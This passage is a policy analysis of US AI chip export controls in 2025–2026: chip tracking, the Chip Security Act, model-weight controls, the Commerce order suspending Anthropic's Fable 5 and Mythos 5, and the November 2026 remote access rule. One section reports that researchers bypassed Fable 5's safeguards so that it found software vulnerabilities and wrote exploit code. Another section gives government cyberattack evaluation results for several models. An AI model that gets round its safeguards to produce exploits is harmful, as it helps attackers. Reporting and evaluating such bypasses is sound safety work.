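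### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that uses communication delays with its own servers to locate chips, reportedly starting with Blackwell. The company announced the software as opt-in, so it can help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but a smuggler would not turn it on.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct BIS to require stronger measures. Reuters had reported that one of them, Representative Bill Foster, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill does not include that. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoids mandatory "kill switches", excludes consumer hardware and puts off more intrusive measures until after a feasibility study.

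The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Its central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification, as far as is practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted them.

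The definition covers much more than the tracking device the phrase suggests. It includes periodic on-site audits or inventories, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that statements from companies could also qualify. Commerce could require delay-based verification for every chip or accept paperwork similar to what exporters already provide. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator might have time to prepare for an audit. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rules.

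The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, which suggests that the office did not expect Commerce to hire many inspectors.

By July, senators planned to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. The Chip Security Act had not become law as of December 5, 2026.

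### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which broke the story, asked about it.

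Trade associations also want companies to validate the technology globally before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. The center cites the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's earlier statement that location software was "technically feasible to develop". Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

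The supporters have the stronger argument on feasibility. However, these examples do not show how well the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it. Alphabet runs the data centers that house its chips, so it has no reason to try.

Security is a more serious concern. Hackers can attack any function that communicates with outside servers, and a flaw in it could affect every chip of the same model. According to CSIS, the draft forbids features that weaken cybersecurity and requires Commerce to ensure the mechanisms do not introduce exploitable flaws. However, a legal ban cannot prevent an engineering mistake. The risk is smaller if the chip only has to sign a number and send it back, since advanced chips can already prove their identity this way. Remote shutdown would be far more dangerous, because an attacker who gained access could disable whole data centers.

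Chipmakers also fear losing customers, but three technology firms told Congress in a letter that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC News report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The firms develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill. The Center for AI Safety, which has no such commercial interest, also argues that BIS could allow more exports to countries it now worries about if it could see where chips were.

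That may persuade a data center in Malaysia that wants faster licenses, but it is unlikely to persuade China, given its earlier suspicions about tracking features in the H20. Beijing also denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If Nvidia had to include location checks in chips it sold legally to China, Chinese officials would have another reason to discourage companies from buying them. But the landmarks can be used to check chips in third countries without China's permission, which is a real advantage over end-use checks inside China.

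### From location to use

With a reliable registry and cooperative owners, these methods could establish at least which country most working chips are in. That would make it harder to do what the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Identifying who uses a chip would still require documents and ownership records, and a location check would not detect that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

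Avellar and Grunewald offer only two methods for checking how chips are used. In the simpler one, an auditor compares a customer's stated use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would stand out, but a front company can choose a business that explains its orders.

The other method measures how much computing each customer of a cloud company has used:

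total operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a customer rents 1,000 of them for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. If the cloud company cannot measure utilization and assumes 40 percent when the real figure is 20 percent, it will report twice the true amount. A customer can also split its work among several companies, which would then have to share their records to calculate the total.

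Chips might eventually keep this count themselves. Ansari describes a proposal to build about 10,000 tiny security blocks into a chip, taking up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Each block would use up an allowance as the chip worked. Nvidia's chips already have counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

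Even a perfect counter would record only the amount of arithmetic. Electricity meters have a similar limit, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI training run. To tell a civilian model from a military one, an inspector would need to see the customer's data or code, which few companies would show a foreign government, or rely on what the customer says about them. Flagging only very large users would not solve the problem either. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying work, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

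## Controls on models, and how well chips stand in for them, 2025 to 2026

The United States has twice aimed export controls at AI models themselves. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of some models on the Commerce Control List, choosing the models by how much computation their training used, but it never enforced the control. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models without a license. He imposed the restriction, which lasted 18 days, because officials feared what foreign military intelligence might do with the models.

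### A limit on training operations

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a model's design is often public or fairly easy to work out, but producing a new set of weights takes another training run. BIS wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to leave the country only under strict security.

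For this purpose the rule created ECCN 4E091, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) describes as the first control of its kind. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A common formula gives a rough count:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 34 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. At 40 percent utilization, 32,000 H100s would need about three months to do it.

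A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP, but it cannot calculate how many operations went into training a model from the file of weights alone, because the file does not show how many tokens the developer trained it on. BIS would have had to rely on the records of the developer, or of the cloud company that supplied the chips.

The entry exempted open weights, which anyone can download. A license requirement would do little once weights are online, but the exemption meant that BIS could treat two equally dangerous models differently because one developer had published its weights.

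4E091 also had no test of what a model could do. BIS warned in the same rule that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Training such a specialized model might take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the entry would then not cover it, while a harmless model above the threshold would need a license. Officials could consider a model's performance when reviewing an application, but not when deciding whether a developer had to apply.

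No developer ever had to, and BIS repealed 4E091 in November 2026.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order was an "is informed" letter, the kind the government had used to restrict the A100 and the H20. Commerce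 has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

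According to the law firm, Commerce had never before this order treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The firm said Commerce had also never used a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

The order's treatment of access was its most doubtful part. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the server sends back only the answer, and the weights stay where they are. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely like this is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

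Commerce needed a different argument for foreigners inside the United States. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to them counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a model's answer releases its technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

The essay also considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access to a model may give away part of what its weights contain. A rival developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the finished program that a computer runs, and the EAR do not treat handing over the finished program as a deemed export.

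Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This argument could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is harder to use it to justify a ban on all foreign use, unless the developer's filters cannot separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

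### What officials said about the risk

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on Bloomberg's copy of the same letter, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the users officials were worried about but did not explain what the models would let them do.

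The explanation came from other sources. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

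Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger because it wanted the order lifted, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. If the claim is right, the demonstration showed a gap in the safeguards but was poor evidence that Fable 5 gave foreign spies something they lacked.

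### Why nobody could use the models

The order let American citizens and permanent residents keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but this does not show whether someone in Chicago is a US citizen or a French student, and an American in Paris was still allowed to use the models. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone within hours.

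Chip exporters also have difficulty identifying users, but a data center operator may have a few dozen large customers, and an exporter can ask for their ownership papers. By contrast, Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

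Anthropic could withdraw the models from every user at once and restore access later because it ran them on servers it could control. No chip control can be as complete, since BIS cannot shut off an H100 that has reached Shenzhen. Nobody can withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded, either.

### The terms of restoration

Commerce restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and dropped the license requirement for a list of named organizations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but did not apply to Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes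 two weeks of intense daily talks.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organizations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

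Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to report significant bypasses of those safeguards quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government. Exporters of H200s also had to accept conditions, but BIS had set those out in a published rule.

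Four House members, two from each party, asked on June 18 what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction and who in the administration would decide. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asks whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard. A chipmaker can answer the equivalent questions about its chips from their datasheets.

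Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed measure of a bypass's severity. It has proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A common score would make disputes easier to follow, but experts would still have to judge each part. The score for added capability would also fall as other models improved, even if the bypassed model did not change.

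### Approval without a published limit

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

OpenAI nonetheless held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. The center is a political opponent of the administration, but the GPT-5.6 launch fits its description.

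The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists what remained unknown: which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether developers may still share models with other governments. Conner also wrote the center's earlier article. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

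### How the judgments differ

| | Chip limits in 3A090 | Model weights in 4E091 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a license | TPP and performance density | 10²⁶ training operations | Officials' view of the risk from two named models |
| Main evidence | Datasheet or laboratory test | Developer's training records | A demonstration of bypassed safeguards |
| When the evidence exists | Before the first sale | After training | After release, in this case |
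| Time before companies had to comply | Days to months by rule, none by letter | Four months, never enforced | None |
| What a company can dispute | The calculation | The count of operations | Whether the danger is real and new |

The government can restrict a model as quickly as a chip by sending an "is informed" letter, but officials have to find out more before restricting a model. When the government restricted the H20, it could read the chip's memory bandwidth in Nvidia's specifications. Before restricting Fable 5, it needed to know whether the bypass gave attackers a real advantage, and after two weeks of testing, the company and the government had still not published a shared account of whether it did.

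Industry associations have often contested chip limits on policy grounds in comments on BIS's rules, but nobody seriously disputes that an H100 has a TPP above 4,800. In Anthropic's case the facts were in dispute, and the company had no hearing before the order took effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who could no longer use Fable 5, still sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

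Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by law. Rozenshtein also calls on Congress to set standards. Such a process would make decisions fairer but slower, and it would still need evaluators who can determine what a model can do.

### What a fixed chip limit means as chips improve

Chip limits avoid that problem only if chips are a good stand-in for the models people make with them. The limits are fixed numbers, while chips improve quickly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 Nvidia chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

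The table shows what would happen at those rates if BIS set a limit equal to the best chip's performance and then didn't change it.

| Years after the limit | Best chip's arithmetic speed, relative to the limit | Best chip's memory bandwidth, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 11.3 times | 2.8 times |

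On these trends, a buyer restricted to chips below an unchanged limit falls further behind each year, faster in arithmetic than in memory. The H200 policy of January 2026 limits both, so if BIS changed neither limit, the arithmetic limit (TPP) would become restrictive much sooner. BIS has less need to raise its limits than officials did in the 1990s because it exempts many consumer chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared the TPP of Nvidia's best chip with that of the best chip it could export to restricted countries. The gap was 23.6-fold when the H20 was the best exportable chip. It fell to 3.54-fold once the government agreed to H200 sales, the same as it would have been under the October 2022 rule.

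These ratios probably overstate the gap for training. They imply a TPP of about 56,000 for Nvidia's B300, which the chip reaches only with 4-bit arithmetic (14,000 trillion operations per second × 4). Developers have mostly trained large models with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the B300 is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. TPP is the highest score at any bit length, so a chipmaker that adds very fast 4-bit arithmetic can widen the official gap without making most training much faster.

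### DeepSeek and what Chinese developers say

The best-known argument against chip limits is based on the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model was competitive with leading American models of the time.

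V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around 3 percent of the threshold in 4E091. A very capable model could fall far below a limit based on training operations.

V3 is weaker evidence against chip limits than it looks. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which had the H100's full TPP but slower connections between chips, and its engineers rearranged the training to compensate. Their success supports BIS's 2023 decision to stop relying on interconnect bandwidth, but it does not show that they could have done the same with chips as slow as the H20.

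Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview published in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on its next generation of models.

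Companies might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product or to get help from their government. But DeepSeek published its comment in a technical report meant to show off the model, where admitting a weakness had little obvious benefit. The statements are good evidence that a lack of chips constrained these companies, but they don't show how much better the models would have been with more chips.

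### The gap between the models

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

In cybersecurity, the subject of the June letter, a direct comparison is available. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published the results on July 23, 2026, a week after its release. Woodward and Rogoyski report the main figures:

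| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | About 20 |

The testers turned off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary users would not have gotten the same results. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by July 27. Once the weights were published, neither Moonshot nor the US government, through a license requirement, could withdraw the model.

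If chips matter, American developers should be ahead, but more experienced staff or better data could also explain their lead. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which depends more on access to a stronger model than on chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models.

### Does efficiency defeat the limits?

Models need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a great deal between tests. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

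Better chips explain only a small part of this. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year. If costs fell 13-fold and chips accounted for a factor of 1.41, the remaining factor of about 9 came from better models and software, fuller use of the chips, or lower profit margins. Epoch AI's estimate also concerns the cost of running a model, and the computing power needed to train one may fall at a different rate.

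Critics of chip limits argue that, with such gains, a limit that BIS never changes would prevent less and less of what officials were worried about. If a task needs 10,000 restricted chips today and a tenth of the computing power next year, a developer might then be able to do it with weaker chips that it can buy legally, though it would need more than 1,000 of them.

Supporters reply that developers with more chips benefit from the same discoveries. Suppose an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and a new method makes both ten times as efficient. The Chinese company can now match what the American company could do before, but the American company can go further because it still has ten times as much computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which suggests that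 leading developers spend their savings on larger projects.

Both arguments are right about different things. If the two companies keep the same amounts of computing power and learn of each new method at the same time, the follower's delay is:

delay in years = log(advantage in computing power) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Efficiency rises 13-fold a year |
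|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 year | 0.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 30-fold | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |

A seven-month delay therefore does not prove that chip limits have failed. When efficiency improves quickly, even a large advantage in chips gives a lead of less than a year, though models may improve a great deal in that time. The calculation is only illustrative because the 13-fold figure is for running models and companies do not share every method.

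Efficiency gains that reach every developer do little harm to the policy if officials mainly want American developers to stay ahead. They do more harm if officials want to keep a particular ability, such as writing browser exploits, away from a foreign military. As efficiency improves, chip limits can still delay a Chinese developer's acquiring that ability, but they become less likely to prevent it. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for example to fix vulnerable software.

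Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap will last long. They compare the controls to Britain's attempts to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the industrial revolution, when the technology still reached the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is a fair warning about permanent controls, but it is less useful for judging a policy whose supporters hope to gain a few years.

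### Which chips trained the models

Testing how well chips stand in for model capability requires comparing the chips each developer used with the models it produced. For most Chinese models, the public does not know which chips the developer used. They might have been chips smuggled in after the limits took effect, chips rented legally in Malaysia, A800s or H800s bought before October 2023, H20s, or Huawei chips.

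A Chinese company's chip may not be evidence of Chinese manufacturing, because TSMC made key dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 only marginally more powerful than the 910C. They cite an estimate that Huawei and similar companies had 5.3 percent of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025 and would have 2.2 percent in 2027. If those figures are right, China's main problem is how many chips it can make.

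The conclusion to draw from Kimi K3 depends on which chips Moonshot used and how it obtained them. If Moonshot trained the model on smuggled B200s, enforcement failed, and the model is little evidence about whether chips matter. If it rented B200s abroad, the law was enforced as written but had a gap. Training on H800s would be evidence of the mistake in the 2022 limits, and training entirely on H20s would be stronger evidence that developers can work around low TPP.

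National chip totals are not enough to judge how well limits on chips stand in for limits on models. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips has a wide range and does not show which developers had them. Rented chips add computing power that a count of chips inside China may miss. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's report on V3 gave the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, which is enough to estimate the computing power used for that one model if the report is accurate.

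## The remote access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It took the same view of foreigners' remote use of software on American servers.

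BIS had no special controls on AI chips when it wrote those opinions. After October 2022, the opinions gave Chinese developers a legal way around the new limits. A customer in Hangzhou could send data to a server in Malaysia and get the results back, while the chips stayed there under someone else's ownership. Megaspeed ran its rental business on this basis.

BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule covers the same chips as earlier rules but uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

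### A license requirement based on headquarters

BIS had already restricted a simpler route, in which a Chinese company bought chips through a subsidiary abroad. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company operates.

This requirement nearly got lost in later revisions. According to guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on May 31, 2026, it originally placed the requirement among the EAR's end-user controls. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to a different section, making it part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied.

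According to the guidance, it had not. The legal alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, as long as their other activities complied with the EAR.

The headquarters requirement still depended on who received the chips. An exporter needed a license to send 1,000 H200s to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary, but not to send them to an independent Malaysian company, which could then rent them all to Alibaba.

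### What now needs a license

The November rule adds an end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A customer's nationality again depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The control applies wherever the data center is located, in Germany as well as in Malaysia.

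BIS restricts the chips on their way to the data center and then restricts what the operator may do with them, but it did not reclassify renting as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The remote access bill that the House passed in January would have closed the gap more directly.

The approach seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. Installing an H200 in Virginia involves neither an export nor an in-country transfer, so unless another rule prevents it, a Chinese company could still rent chips located in the United States.

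Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the control broader than a check at the time of sale:

- **Linked data centers:** The 12 million limit applies to a single data center or to several that work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network.
- **Changes of use:** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a license before it starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.
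- **Foreign equipment:** The EAR often exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is small enough. Suppliers can't use that exemption here, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not help.

The supercomputer control of October 2022 did not count computers linked over long distances, but under the new rule, an operator with linked data centers in Johor and Jakarta may have to count them together.

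A change of use is also where the rule differs most from a usual export control. An operator that signs a contract with a new customer can need the US government's permission even if the chips stay in the same racks they have been in for two years.

BIS will review applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial it still applies to Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. A Malaysian operator could therefore have a better chance of getting a license to rent 1,000 H200s to Alibaba than an exporter would of getting one to sell them to Alibaba's local subsidiary. This makes some sense because an operator that keeps the chips can cut the customer off later.

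### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 stay under the limit (757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824) and 758 exceed it. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. The Rubin row uses Nvidia's advertised range of 4-bit speeds for the chip, from about 35,000 trillion operations per second for training to 50,000 trillion for running models.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Equipment |
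|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Just under 5 racks of 72 chips |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 | 3 racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 61 to 86 | About 1 rack of 72 chips |

The 95 H200 servers would draw 10.2 kilowatts each, or a little under a megawatt in total. Renting 757 H200s for a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, would cost about $13 million, which is a small sum for a large Chinese internet company.

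The limit prevents a Chinese company from training a very large model at one rented site, but still allows it to train a good one. A customer with 757 H200s would need about five months to do as much computing as DeepSeek used to train V3, and more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The limit is effectively tighter for newer chips because their fast 4-bit arithmetic raises their TPP. A customer that rents B300s up to the limit gets roughly a third less 16-bit computing than one that rents H200s.

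Aggregate TPP also adds up the chips' speeds without counting how long they are used. A company that rents 757 H200s all year stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first company does far more computing.

### Five countries with a new license requirement

The rule separately requires a license to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data center will have no Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

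The choice of Southeast Asia fits the evidence from the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases and from customs records, but none of the three main smuggling cases involves Brazil.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, but the supplier has to report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each want 5,000 B200s for neighboring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a license from BIS.

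The practical justification for the exemption is that US authorities can demand records much more easily from an American company than from a foreign one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors. American companies are still subject to the control on remote access, so an American company's data center in Johor needs a license before it supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

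BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies that take part in evasion could be added to the Entity List. The new rule relies more on threats than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had offered governments larger quotas in return for security agreements. BIS will need to detect evasion before it can judge whether a government is tolerating it.

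### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule as stuck in "regulatory purgatory". The law firm warned companies planning data centers that this administration or a later one could start enforcing the rule. A data center takes years to build and pay for, so a quota that isn't enforced now could still affect an investment.

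The November rule removes the worldwide license requirement, most of the related license exceptions, and ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. It restores the earlier country-based requirements, which cover China and the other D:5 countries as well as most of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception that helps companies send chips abroad for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

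Poland was outside the group of 18 favored allies, so the AI Diffusion Rule gave it a basic quota, which a Polish company's order for 60,000 H200s would have exceeded by itself. After the repeal, the same order needs no license unless the buyer has a Chinese parent, plans to serve too many Chinese customers or falls under another end-use control. BIS no longer has to keep a running total for Poland, but someone has to know who the Polish company's customers are.

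### What an operator has to know

To apply the 12 million limit, an operator can look up each chip's TPP and multiply it by the number of chips. But it must also decide which of those chips are serving Chinese companies, and datasheets don't include that information.

Suppose an operator has 2,000 H200s. It rents 400 to one Chinese company, 300 to another and 200 to a reseller in Singapore, and keeps the rest for European customers. The preamble to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so that wording leaves unclear whether the operator should add its Chinese customers together. If it should, the two direct customers account for 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, which is within the limit. The operator would then exceed the limit if the reseller passed 58 or more of its 200 chips on to Chinese companies.

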